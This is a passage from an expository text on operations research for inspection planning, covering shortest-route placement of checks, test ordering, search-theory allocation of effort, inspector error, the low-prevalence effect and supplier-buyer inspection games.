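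Lindsay and Bishop applied dynamic programming to two versions of the problem, one with a fixed cost for each escape and one with a required quality level for the output. The network can handle both. When checks are perfect, the outgoing defect rate depends only on where the last inspection is, so a quality requirement rules out some of the final arcs. If the three-stage line may ship up to four defects per 100 units and escapes have no other cost, the last inspection must come after stage 2 or stage 3. The cheapest plan is then a single inspection after stage 2, at 1.8 per unit. If the line may not ship any defects, the cheapest plan costs 3.0.

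White also covered the case in which inspection effort is limited. In Trippi's version, the factory has a fixed number of inspectors and can place each at one point. The network gets an extra layer of nodes for each inspector, and every inspection moves the route to the next layer, so a route cannot use more inspectors than the factory has. On the three-stage line, having one inspector instead of two raises the minimum cost from 3.0 to 3.2 per unit. After the cost of the checks, a second inspector saves 0.2 per unit, or 200 for a batch of 1,000. If setting up a second inspection station costs more than that, the factory should use only one.

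Later operations can make an inspection physically impossible, as when an outer casing covers a connection that needs testing. If an inspector must check operation i before operation j begins, Raviv deletes every arc in the network that starts before i and ends at j or later. This excludes some plans that would work in practice, since an inspector at j could still check for other defects. Glenn Lindsay's 1968 doctoral thesis allowed each inspection to cover any chosen set of defect types, but Trippi judged that the method would become too slow for long lines. On lines that branch, choosing the best plan for each branch separately does not always give the best plan for the whole factory.

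### Scrap and the order of tests

Some defects cannot be repaired. If a machine removes too little material from a part, the operator can put it through again, but if it removes too much, the part is scrap and any further work on it is wasted. Garey (1972), in *Optimal Test Point Selection for Sequential Manufacturing Processes*, gives semiconductor production as an example of a process where this matters. Suppose the first stage ruins 20 units in a batch of 1,000 and each later stage costs 0.20 per unit. Waiting until after stage 4 to inspect then wastes 20 × 3 × 0.20 = 12 on the ruined units.

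The arcs can include this cost, but it is easy to get wrong. Kao (1976), in *Comments on "Shortest Route Models for Allocation of Inspection Effort"*, noticed that White had left it out for the stretch of line after the last inspection. The correction changed four arc costs in White's example but not the optimal plan.

Scrap also affects what an inspector should do at a single inspection point. An inspector who has to test for several scrap-causing defects can stop as soon as one test fails, so the order of the tests affects the cost. If test i costs c_i and the unit fails it with probability p_i, independently of the other tests, the average cost per unit is

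c_1 + (1 − p_1) × c_2 + (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × c_3 + …

According to Grieshop's *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (1972), W. H. Price posed this problem in 1959 and proposed calculating the cost of every possible order. Ten tests can be run in more than 3.6 million orders. A much quicker method is to run the tests in increasing order of c/p, cost divided by defect probability. Grieshop credits the proof to Mitten, while Trippi credits Cyrus Derman with finding the rule.

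The proof compares two neighbouring tests, a and b. Let R be the probability that a unit passes all the tests before them. If the inspector runs a first, the two tests cost

R × [c_a + (1 − p_a) × c_b].

If the inspector runs b first, they cost

R × [c_b + (1 − p_b) × c_a].

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

R × (p_b × c_a − p_a × c_b),

which is negative when c_a/p_a is less than c_b/p_b. The test with the lower ratio should therefore come first. Swapping the two has no effect on the cost of any other test, because a unit has the same chance of passing both in either order. Any sequence that is not in increasing order of c/p contains at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Swapping that pair lowers the cost, and repeating this eventually sorts the whole sequence, so no other order can be cheaper.

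Suppose test A costs 9 and finds a defect in 30 percent of units, B costs 1 and finds one in 1 percent, and C costs 2 and finds one in 20 percent. The ratios of cost to probability of finding a defect are 30, 100 and 10, so the best order is C, A, B, at an average cost of 9.76. Running the tests from cheapest to most expensive (B, C, A) costs 10.11 on average, and running them from most to least likely to find a defect (A, C, B) costs 10.96.

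Sorting by c/p from lowest to highest gives the same order as sorting by p/c from highest to lowest, and p/c is the review value without the escape loss. The escape loss doesn't affect the order because the inspector eventually scraps a defective unit whichever test comes first, so only the testing cost varies. For repairable defects, the order makes no difference because the inspector has to complete all the tests. Grieshop also describes an extension to US Army basic training, where recruits can repeat a course several times before failing for good. The course with the highest chance of final failure per unit of expected training cost should run first.

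### How much the exact plan matters

Trippi, whose master's thesis at MIT White supervised, programmed the network model on a time-shared IBM 7094 computer and tried it on invented data. The largest line had 48 identical stages, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a repairable defect and a 2 percent chance of ruining the unit. Each stage cost $0.20 per unit and each repair $2, and every defective unit that left the factory cost $20. The program took a little over two minutes to find the cheapest plan, which had four inspections, after the 10th, 21st, 34th and 48th stages. The costs for a batch of 1,000 units were as follows:

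| Inspection points | Total cost | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $19,386 | 441% |
| 1 | $4,548 | 27% |
| 2 | $3,775 | 5.4% |
| 3 | $3,620 | 1.1% |
| 4 | $3,580 | – |
| 5 | $3,580 | 0.01% |
| 6 | $3,599 | 0.5% |
| 8 | $3,662 | 2.3% |
| 10 | $3,740 | 4.5% |

The program optimised the placements for up to four points, and Trippi spaced the larger numbers roughly evenly by hand. In this case at least, it was safer to have too many inspection points than too few, since doubling the number from four to eight raised the total by about 2 percent, while halving it to two raised it by more than 5 percent.

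The exact placement mattered even less. Trippi tried four ways of spacing six inspection points, and the costs differed by less than 0.1 percent. Moving a point in the middle of the line lengthens the gap on one side and shortens the gap on the other, so the extra cost and the saving nearly cancel.

But all four of these plans kept an inspection at the end of the line, where no later check could catch a missed defect. Trippi's figures imply that moving the cheapest plan's final inspection one stage earlier would add about $540 in escape losses and save less than $40 elsewhere, raising the total cost by about 14 percent.

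The result also depends on the stages being alike. In a second run, Trippi made processing costs rise steadily along the line, from $0.15 per unit at the first stage to $2.50 at the last. The cheapest plan now had 18 inspection points, closer together towards the end, and cost $4,551. The best plan with three points cost $8,667, nearly twice as much. A factory that adds expensive materials or labour late in production therefore has much more to gain from planning its inspections carefully.

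A third run, with ten stages, varied the fixed cost of setting up each inspection station. At $15 per batch, it was cheapest to inspect after every stage. From $20 to $50, the cheapest plan had five stations. A manager who cut the fixed cost from $20 to $15 would save $25 by keeping the five stations but about $38 by switching to ten, so an estimate based on the current plan can understate the saving.

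### An application at Hewlett-Packard

Trippi expected collecting the data to be harder than doing the calculations. Factories rarely recorded how often each stage caused defects, and a special study might change the results by drawing attention to the line. He also called for evidence from real factories. Almost three decades later, Chevalier and Wein wrote in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (1997) that theirs appeared to be the first paper in the field to apply a model to an industrial facility.

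The facility was a Hewlett-Packard plant that made about 50 types of circuit board. It put every board through three tests. The first measured individual components, the second ran the board under simulated working conditions, and the third tested the finished product. Inspection accounted for about half the total manufacturing cost, and the managers vaguely felt that the plant was testing too much.

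Chevalier and Wein compared all eight combinations of tests for three representative types of board. The best plan skipped the second test for one type, the first test for another, and both the first and third for the remaining type. They estimated that this would reduce the total cost of tests, repairs and undetected defects by 20, 6.5 and 23 percent. This variation in the best plan is a reason not to use one plan for every product. One type had about three times as many defects as another, and the kinds of defect also differed.

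These savings are model estimates that rest on some rough assumptions. The number of defects that reach a test depends on which tests came before it, but the plant had only ever used one plan, so Chevalier and Wein had to extrapolate from its records to other plans, with help from the engineers. Their model also allowed for tests that miss defects or reject sound boards.

The plant used the model for about two years and dropped the component test for a number of new boards. Before the study, its managers had been inclined to rely more on that test and omit the second one. The engineers believed the changes saved a lot of money, but they could not separate the model's effect on costs or field failures from the effects of other changes.

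### When inspectors cannot check everything the plan requires

The all-or-none result assumes that the factory can carry out as many checks as the cheapest plan requires, so a limit on the number of checks can affect it. A limit on the number of inspection points does not, because the manager still checks all or none of the units at each point.

Suppose the inspectors on the three-stage line have time for only 1.5 checks per unit on average. Inspecting every unit after both stage 2 and stage 3 would take two checks per unit. Inspecting every unit after stage 3 alone takes one check per unit and costs 3.2, but leaves a third of the inspectors' time unused. Checking half the units after stage 2 and all of them after stage 3 lowers the average cost to 3.1. This is an *interior solution*, in which inspectors check some units with a probability strictly between zero and one.

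The best policy departs only slightly from all-or-none inspection. The manager chooses what share of the units follows each of the eight plans. The shares must add up to one, and the average number of checks must stay within the limit. Minimising the average cost is then a linear program, because the cost and both constraints are linear in the shares. With only two constraints, some optimal solution always uses at most two of the plans. If the limit were 0.5 checks per unit, for example, the best policy would be to inspect half the units after stage 3 and not inspect the rest, at an average cost of 5.6.

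The critical ratio explains why mixing two plans is worthwhile only when inspection is limited. With 1.5 checks per unit available, one more check would save 0.2. If the manager added this shadow price to the cost of every check, inspecting after stage 3 alone and inspecting after stages 2 and 3 would both cost 3.4 per unit, and every other plan would cost more. The all-or-none rule still holds at this higher price, but the two plans tie, so the manager divides the units between them to use exactly the time available. With only 0.5 checks per unit, the shadow price rises to 4.8.

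A quality requirement that applies to the average has the same effect. Suppose the three-stage line may ship an average of two defects per 100 units, and escapes have no other cost. The manager can meet this limit by checking every unit after stage 2 and half of them after stage 3, at a cost of 2.4 per unit. Checking every unit at both points would cost 3.0 per unit and give better quality than required.

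Inspection can worsen the shortage of capacity. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) observes that traditional models arrive at all-or-none policies without recognising the load that inspection and repair add to a production system. But inspection can also reduce the load on the machines. In Raviv's model, defective units return to the first stage after the previous inspection and repeat the work. If the three-stage line did this and inspected only at the end, 15.3 percent of units would fail each time, so every machine would process the average unit 1.18 times. A second inspection after stage 2 would lower the averages to 1.13 for the first two machines and 1.04 for the third. A machine with 15 percent spare capacity could keep up only with the second inspection. Raviv's method removes any arc that would overload a machine or an inspection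 station, then looks for the shortest route through the remaining arcs.

Yao and Zheng (1999), in *Sequential Inspection Under Capacity Constraints*, studied capacity limits in factories that make products in batches in several stages. A problem in semiconductor wafer fabrication prompted their work. They modelled the problem as a constrained Markov decision program, in which a manager repeatedly decides what to do next based on the current situation, while staying within resource limits. The optimal policy is a series of thresholds, with some randomisation at each.

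Thresholds had already appeared in related work without a capacity limit. Chen, Yao and Zheng (1998), in *Quality control for products supplied with warranty*, considered batches whose defect rate is unknown in advance, like the new supplier's crate, and showed that the best policy is to compare the results so far with a threshold. *Coordinated quality control in a two-stage system* found that thresholds also apply at the first of two linked stages, while the second needs both thresholds and priorities.

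A simple example shows why some batches are chosen at random. Suppose an inspector checks 20 units from every batch and has time to finish checking 30 percent of the batches. Half of the batches show no defects in the first 20 units, 25 percent show one, 15 percent show two, and 10 percent show three or more. Finishing only the batches with at least two defects would leave some time unused, because they make up 25 percent of the total. Finishing those with one defect as well would bring the total to 50 percent, which is more than the inspector has time for. The inspector should therefore finish every batch with two or more defects and one in five of the batches with exactly one, chosen at random.

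In this example, the inspector randomises at a single threshold. Yao and Zheng proved that their multistage problem never requires randomising at more than two threshold values, and that solving a linear program gives the complete policy. At all other values, the results so far determine whether the inspector should continue or stop.

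## Checks that can miss a defect, from wartime search theory to inspector-error models

White's shortest-route model of a production line assumes that a check finds every defect the line has made so far. If inspectors sometimes miss defects, the manager must also decide how long to inspect each item and whether to have it checked again. The US Navy faced a similar decision in the Second World War, when it had limited time to search for a submarine that could be in any of several areas of sea. Bernard Koopman wrote up the Navy's research in 1946, and *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the main results.

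### Why extra effort finds less and less

Suppose a submarine lies somewhere in a region of area A. A ship travels a distance s through the region and on average detects targets in a strip of width W along its path. Koopman assumed that the path is random, because navigation errors make any real search partly random. Divide the path into N short pieces. If each piece detects the submarine with probability W × s / (N × A), independently of the others, the chance that they all miss it is

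(1 − W × s / (N × A))^N,

which approaches exp(−W × s / A) as N grows. Writing x for W × s / A, the search effort, gives the detection probability

d = 1 − exp(−x).

With one unit of effort, the ship sweeps an area as large as the whole region. But it crosses some water twice and misses some altogether, so it finds the submarine only 63 percent of the time. A second unit raises this to 86 percent and a third to 95 percent.

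### Dividing effort between items

Now let a reviewer spend effort x_i on item i, which is defective with probability p_i. The expected number of defects found is the sum of

p_i × (1 − exp(−x_i))

over all items, and the efforts must add up to the review budget. A little more effort on item i finds p_i × exp(−x_i) more defects per unit of effort. If this return is higher for one item than for another that is receiving effort, the reviewer should move some effort to the first. At the optimum, every item that receives effort therefore has the same return, λ, and no other item has a higher one. Setting p_i × exp(−x_i) equal to λ gives

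x_i = ln(p_i / λ) if p_i is greater than λ, and x_i = 0 otherwise.

The reviewer chooses λ so that the efforts use up the budget. As in the earlier budget problems, λ is the shadow price. Charnes and Cooper (1958), in *The Theory of Search*, formulated the problem as a convex program so that methods from linear programming could solve it.

Koopman's problem involved a single submarine, which could not be in two regions at once, so the sum was the probability of finding it. For independent items, the same sum is the expected number of defects found, because expected values always add up. The items' probabilities need not total 1, but the derivation does not depend on their total.

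For example, three items might have defect probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, with a budget of 2 units. If only the first two receive effort, then ln(0.40 / λ) + ln(0.20 / λ) = 2, so λ is 0.104. The third item's probability is below λ, which confirms that it should receive nothing.

| Plan | Effort on each item | Defects found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 1.35, 0.65, 0 | 0.392 |
| One unit on each of the first two | 1, 1, 0 | 0.379 |
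| Everything on the first | 2, 0, 0 | 0.346 |
| Equal split | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.316 |

Under the optimal plan, the reviewer has a 74 percent chance of finding a defect in the first item if there is one, and a 48 percent chance for the second. The chance that an item has a defect and the reviewer misses it is 10.4 percent for each of these two, twice the chance for the unchecked third item. With a budget below 0.69 units, the reviewer should check only the first item. The reviewer should check the third only if the budget exceeds 3.47 units.

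Deming's rule and the extreme-point theorem for production lines lead to all-or-none checking because cost is linear in the amount of checking. Here returns diminish, so the best effort varies smoothly with p above the cutoff. There is still a cutoff, and in this example it matters more than the exact division of effort above it. Giving one unit to each of the first two items finds 3 percent fewer defects than the optimum, while the equal split finds 19 percent fewer.

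Items may also differ in escape loss and in how quickly a reviewer can find their defects. If the detection probability for item i is 1 − exp(−k_i × x_i), the optimal effort is

x_i = ln(k_i × p_i × L_i / λ) / k_i,

or zero if k_i × p_i × L_i is below λ. That product is the review value of the first moment spent on the item. In Koopman's problem, k is lower for larger regions, so the searcher may have to ignore a large region even if it is the likeliest place for the submarine.

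### When the formula fails

De Guenin wrote in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) that the exponential curve is fairly realistic for many military applications but has definite drawbacks in others. Engler mentions prospecting for minerals and oil as examples.

Equalising returns also works for other curves, as long as each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. But a reviewer may need time to understand a document before they can find anything wrong with it. Suppose this takes one unit of effort per item in the example above, and the exponential curve applies only after that. Under the earlier optimum, the reviewer would then find 0.117 defects on average, because the second item would get less than the one unit needed to understand it. Spending both units on the first item would raise the average to 0.253. When checks take a lot of effort before they can find anything,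 the best plan is again close to all-or-none.

The formula also depends on the probabilities that go into it. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, points out that these are an analyst's judgement, so the plan maximises the chance of success only according to that judgement. Suppose a target is in one of two areas and a search team has 2 units of effort. If the analyst gives the correct area a probability of 0.8, the team has an 82 percent chance of finding the target, compared with 70 percent at 0.6. If the analyst favours the wrong area, the chance is 26 percent at 0.8 and 55 percent at 0.6, so overconfidence in the wrong area makes the search less likely to succeed. Hong proves that, under mild conditions, some other set of probabilities would always have given a better chance of success. Nobody knows in advance which set that is, so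 the result is no reason to abandon the method.

### When a second check beats a first

Many checks come in a fixed size, such as one X-ray or one reading of a document. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes the corresponding search problem, in which a single object is in one of several boxes. Each look in a box takes time t and finds the object with probability d if it is there. To find it as quickly as possible on average, the searcher should always choose the box with the highest value of

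p × (1 − d)^(m − 1) × d / t,

where m is 1 for the first look in that box, 2 for the second, and so on. The factor (1 − d)^(m − 1) is the chance that all the earlier looks would have missed the object. Lidbetter credits the solution to Blackwell and, independently, to Black. If every look is perfect, the rule becomes "highest p/t first", which is the same as the c/p rule for ordering tests on a production line.

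Suppose the probabilities that an object is in each of three boxes are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, with a 0.35 probability that it is somewhere else. Each look takes the same time and has a 0.7 probability of finding the object if it is in that box. A second look in the first box is worth as much as a first look in a box with a probability of 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12, so it should come after the first look in the 0.20 box but before the first look in the 0.05 box.

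The comparison is slightly different for independent items. Failing to find an object in one box makes every other box more likely, but a clean check of one item does not change the others. By Bayes' rule, the item's own defect probability after a clean check is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d).

If a check misses 30 percent of defects, an item with a 40 percent chance of being defective still has a 16.7 percent chance (0.12 / 0.72) after one check finds nothing. If costs and losses are equal across items, a second check of this item is then better than a first check of any item with a defect probability below 16.7 percent. If the reviewer has to commit to both checks in advance, the threshold falls to 12 percent, because the second check is wasted when the first finds the defect.

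For the same reason, a reviewer of independent items gains by adjusting the plan as results come in, moving on as soon as they find a defect. Engler notes that Koopman found no such gain in the search for a single target. If the first search fails and more effort becomes available, the best way to use it puts the same total effort into each place as a plan made for the larger budget from the start.

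Without a budget limit, the break-even rule determines how many times to check each item. In the one-item example, where a check costs 10 and detects a defect with probability 0.8, and an escape costs 500, another check is worthwhile if the current defect probability is above 2.5 percent.

| Initial defect probability | Most checks worth making |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | 0 |
| 2.5% to 11.4% | 1 |
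| 11.4% to 39% | 2 |
| 39% to 76% | 3 |

The reviewer stops earlier if a check finds a defect. The ranges widen quickly because each clean check removes most of the remaining doubt.

If an item has probability p of being defective and each check catches a defect with probability d, a second check planned in advance finds an extra p × d × (1 − d) defects per item on average. For a given p, this gain is greatest when d is 0.5, because a very good check leaves little to find and a very poor one is unlikely to find what is left. Repeated checks also reject more sound items. If each check wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound items and an item must pass both, nearly 10 percent of sound items are rejected.

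### Fallible inspectors on a production line

Eppen and Hurst (1974) added imperfect checks to the production-line problem in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*. White's network records only where the last check was. But after an imperfect check, a unit may still have defects from any earlier stage, so the manager must also track how likely that is.

Eppen and Hurst showed that the lowest expected cost at each stage is a concave function of the current defect probability, made up of straight segments. It has this shape because the expected cost of any fixed plan for the remaining stages is linear in that probability, and the manager chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost. The best policy usually has one range of probabilities in which to inspect and one in which not to, but they found that this is not always true.

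The three-stage line from the previous section shows how misses affect the value of a check. Suppose each check finds only 80 percent of the defects present, independently of earlier checks. Inspecting only after stage 3 then costs 4.36 per unit instead of 3.2. Inspecting after stages 2 and 3 costs 3.76 instead of 3.0, and is still the cheapest of the eight plans. The saving from the check after stage 2 triples, from 0.2 to 0.6 per unit, because it also catches defects that the check after stage 3 would miss. Repeating the check after stage 3 would cost 1 and save only 0.42.

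Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, compared inspectors who have known, constant error rates with inspectors whose performance varies at random. Under certain conditions, the level of constant error significantly affected how many inspection stations a line should have and where they should go. The variability of the inspectors' performance made little difference.

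This makes sense for a single check, because the expected loss it prevents, p × d × L, depends only on the average d. Variation matters more when the same inspector checks an item twice. Suppose an inspector finds 90 percent of defects on good days and 70 percent on bad days, and has equally many of each. The average is 80 percent, so two independent checks would miss 4 percent of defects. Two checks on the same day miss 1 percent on good days and 9 percent on bad days, or 5 percent on average.

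### Misses that repeat

A more serious problem arises when some defects are hard for anyone to see. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, tested whether people miss the same targets twice. In their first experiment, 20 students looked for a T among Ls in 300 displays, half of which contained a T. Each display appeared twice, with the repeats mixed in at random. If misses are independent, the share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates. When the letters were clearly visible, the share was very close to that product.

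In the next two experiments, the letters varied in shade and appeared on a noisy background that roughly imitated the texture of a mammogram. People missed the same target both times more often than they would have if the misses were independent, especially when the target was faint. Drawing a box around every letter reduced these repeated misses but slowed people down. A dot that jumped around the screen and a square that moved across it in a spiral did not reduce them, which suggests that directing a reviewer's attention to specific places helps.

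A second check is much less useful when it misses the same defects as the first. Suppose a check finds 80 percent of defects, and half of those it misses are ones it will always miss. Repeating the check raises the total found to 89 percent, compared with 96 percent if the misses were independent. No number of further checks can raise the total above 90 percent.

A different kind of check may still find what the first one cannot. In *Optimal sequential inspection policies* (2010), Boros, Goldberg and colleagues studied how to screen shipping containers for nuclear material using document checks and several kinds of sensor. They assumed that repeating a test on the same container gives the same result, since the cargo that shields the material is still there, but that different tests are independent. An inspector should therefore never repeat a test, but must decide which test to use next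 after each possible result. Each complete plan for doing this is a decision tree, and even four tests with two possible results each allow more than a billion trees. Their algorithm finds the best policies for the whole range of budgets without listing all the trees.

Combining tests can find many more dangerous containers for the same money. Suppose dangerous containers are very rare, and a scan costs 5 percent as much as opening a container. The scan flags 80 percent of dangerous containers and 10 percent of harmless ones. Opening 15 percent of containers at random finds 15 percent of the dangerous ones. Scanning every container and opening only those flagged costs about the same and finds 80 percent. The calculation for longer sequences of tests assumes that the tests are independent. Boros and colleagues describe this assumption as common in the field but less self-evident than their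 assumption about repeated tests.

### Choosing what reading to reject at Hewlett-Packard

In these models, the inspector's error rates are given. At the Hewlett-Packard circuit board plant, managers could also choose how strict each test was. A stricter cutoff catches more defects but also rejects more sound boards. Chevalier and Wein therefore tried to choose the cutoffs and the test locations jointly.

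They found that the plant should reject a component when, given its reading, the probability that it is defective exceeds

cost of a repair now / cost of letting a defect reach the next stage.

A plant can apply the break-even rule to a test measurement. If a repair costs 20 and a missed defect costs 200, the plant should reject any item whose measurement implies more than a 10 percent chance of being defective. Rejecting a good item costs as much as rejecting a defective one, because most of the expense is in diagnosing the problem. The decision to skip the next test also affects how strict the current one should be, since a defect missed now becomes more costly if the next test is skipped.

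The plant could not use this rule directly. To apply it, Chevalier and Wein needed to separate the true variation between components from measurement noise, so the plant measured 79 components on each of 10 boards, 10 times on each of three machines. Even with nearly 24,000 measurements, their variance estimates could be off by about 50 percent in either direction. An error of 11 percent in the estimated noise was enough to make the calculation unusable. A cutoff meant for components with a 90 percent chance of being sound could fall where the true chance was between 20 and 40 percent.

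They settled for a simpler rule, which puts the cutoff where a component is equally likely to be sound or defective. To apply it, the plant shifts the specified range by the average measurement error and widens it to allow for noise. For one 100-ohm resistor with a specified range of 99 to 101 ohms, the test should accept readings from 98.88 to 100.92. The engineers found the formula easy to understand and used it for some of their key tests. Chevalier and Wein remark that the plant would probably not have used the optimal rule even if they could have calculated it, because it was too complex.

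About 55 percent of the components that the first test rejected were sound. Chevalier and Wein estimated that the new cutoffs would reduce the cost of this test by roughly 5 percent for the one type of board they examined, a smaller saving than they had estimated for changing which tests to use. They thought their most useful contribution might have been the measurements, because nobody at the plant had studied its measurement errors thoroughly before. For all four inductors in the experiment, the measurement noise was larger than the true variation, so the test could not tell good ones from bad. The plant eventually stopped using the model because its products had changed and it had nobody to update it.

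### When defects are rare

People have no fixed cutoff that an engineer can set, and they tend to become less likely to report a defect when defects are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

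Researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* in many other searches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists examples with letters, road hazards, luggage and medical images. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a similar experiment in which rarity did not increase misses, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

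*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low target prevalence (1 to 30 percent) with one of about 50 percent. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

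A reviewer can miss many more defects just by becoming less willing to flag items. Suppose a reviewer finds 93 percent of defects and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound items. Under the standard model of such decisions, the same reviewer, with no loss of skill, could become less willing to flag items and find only 70 percent of defects, while wrongly flagging about 1 percent of sound items.

When defects are rare, a suspicious-looking item is more likely to be a false alarm, so some extra caution before rejecting it is reasonable. Chevalier and Wein's rule would also require stronger evidence in this case. The extra caution is harmful when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and the reviewer does not allow for that.

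Other researchers put more weight on lapses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew a target was present but had answered too quickly, and could correct the mistake if given the chance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of displays, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. The remedies differ because a chance to correct an answer helps with hasty responses but not with a target the reviewer never noticed.

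Even within one queue, people may miss the rarest kinds of defect most often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer can therefore have a high average detection probability but a very low one for rare defects.

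### What rarity does to the choice of checks

The break-even rule and the review value treat d as a property of the check. If d also depends on how common defects are in the queue, the value of checking one item depends on which other items the reviewer sees.

Suppose a reviewer has a queue of 20 items, 10 of which are defective. At the detection rate from the tool experiment, the reviewer finds 9.3 of the defects on average. A manager then adds 980 safer items, two of which are defective, so only 1.2 percent of the queue is now defective. If the detection rate falls to 70 percent, the reviewer finds an average of 8.4 of the 12 defects, fewer than before the manager added 980 checks. The manager could avoid this by giving the reviewer the two groups separately and saying which is which, as long as the reviewer's expectations adjust to each group.

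Ranking items by defect probability therefore has a side benefit, because it makes defects more common among the items people check. However, the miss rates in this example come from a laboratory task and may not apply to other kinds of review, such as looking for errors in AI outputs.

The effect also makes it easy to overestimate d. A manager might test a reviewer on a set in which half the items are defective, measure d as 0.93, and then use that value for a queue in which 1.2 percent are defective. If a check costs 10 and an escape costs 1,000, the break-even probability appears to be 1.1 percent, so checking seems worthwhile. But if the reviewer's detection probability on the queue is 0.70, the true break-even is 1.4 percent, and the checks cost more than they save. A fall in false alarms could offset part of this, so the manager needs to measure both error rates at the prevalence the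 reviewer will face.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Laboratory studies with such feedback may therefore overstate the effect for workplaces where reviewers seldom learn about their mistakes.

The effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. A more recent paper, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, reports a large reduction in the effect in three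 experiments with about 40 adults each, when people had to pick out whatever looked most like the target, whether or not a target was present.

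## Suppliers who respond to inspection: the models of Tapiero and colleagues, 1986 to 2007

The models of production lines and fallible inspectors assume that the defect probability doesn't depend on how much the buyer inspects. But reducing defects costs money, and a supplier who knows that the buyer won't inspect can save that money. From the 1980s, Charles Tapiero and several co-authors studied what happens when other people react to a firm's quality control. In a *Tapiero-type model*, the supplier's quality and the buyer's inspection respond to each other.

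The earliest of these papers, *Quality Control and the Sales Process* (Lee and Tapiero, 1986), links quality control to sales. A customer who receives a bad unit may buy elsewhere next time, so the escape loss is larger than the cost of a repair. Deming and Baudin thought nobody could estimate the loss from these missed sales.

Two 1995 papers by Reyniers and Tapiero model the supplier's choices as well as the buyer's. In *Contract design and the control of quality in a conflictual environment*, the supplier chooses how much effort to put into quality, and the buyer, a manufacturer, chooses whether to inspect what arrives. The contract sets the penalty for defective units. Reyniers and Tapiero worked out how the penalty affects both choices, and which contract terms lead the two firms to act as they would if they cooperated. The companion paper, *The Delivery and Control of Quality in Supplier-Producer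 Contracts*, has the same two players, but the contract terms are a price rebate and the cost of after-sales warranties. It also covers how these terms affect the quality of the finished product.

### A simplified game

The following game is much simpler than the published models but has the same structure. For each item, the supplier chooses high effort, which costs 2 and gives a defect probability of 0.05, or low effort, which costs nothing and gives 0.20. The buyer cannot see the effort. A check costs the buyer 5 and always finds a defect, which the supplier then puts right at no further cost apart from a rebate of 20 to the buyer. An escape costs the buyer 30. The average costs per item are:

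| Supplier's effort | Buyer checks | Buyer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| High | Supplier 3, buyer 4 | Supplier 2, buyer 1.5 |
| Low | Supplier 4, buyer 1 | Supplier 0, buyer 6 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the supplier always uses high effort, the buyer saves money by not checking. Once the buyer stops checking, the supplier switches to low effort, the buyer starts checking again, and the supplier goes back to high effort. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the only equilibrium here, both sides vary their actions unpredictably.

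Suppose the buyer checks a share x of the items. High effort then costs the supplier 2 + x × 0.05 × 20, or 2 + x, and low effort costs x × 0.20 × 20, or 4x. High effort is cheaper when x is above 2/3, and low effort is cheaper when x is below that. The supplier is willing to mix the two only when x is exactly 2/3, because the costs are then equal.

For the buyer, checking an item costs 5 − 20p after the rebate and leaving it unchecked costs 30p, where p is the average defect probability. These costs are equal when p = 5/50, or 0.10. For the average to be 0.10, the supplier must use low effort on a share y of the items, where 0.05 + 0.15y = 0.10, so y is 1/3.

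In equilibrium, the buyer checks two-thirds of the items and the supplier uses low effort on one-third. The buyer leaves some items unchecked even though nothing limits the number of checks. On the production line, inspectors checked a fraction of the units only because they were short of time or had to meet an average quality target.

### Each side's choice depends on the other side's costs

Write e for the cost of high effort, g for the amount by which it lowers the defect probability, and R for the rebate. The same steps give

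x = e / (g × R) and p = c / (L + R).

The formula for p is the break-even rule with the rebate added to the loss that a check prevents. The formula for x omits the buyer's checking cost and escape loss, and the formula for p omits the supplier's effort cost.

If a better tool lowers the cost of a check from 5 to 4, the buyer still checks two-thirds of the items, but the average defect probability falls from 0.10 to 0.08. If high effort costs the supplier 1 instead of 2, the supplier uses it no more often, but the buyer checks half as many items.

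This happens because each side must stay unpredictable to the other. If high effort became cheaper and the buyer still checked two-thirds of the items, the supplier would always use high effort. The buyer would then have no reason to check, and the cycle would start again. It stops only when the buyer has cut its checks to the level that leaves the supplier indifferent between high and low effort.

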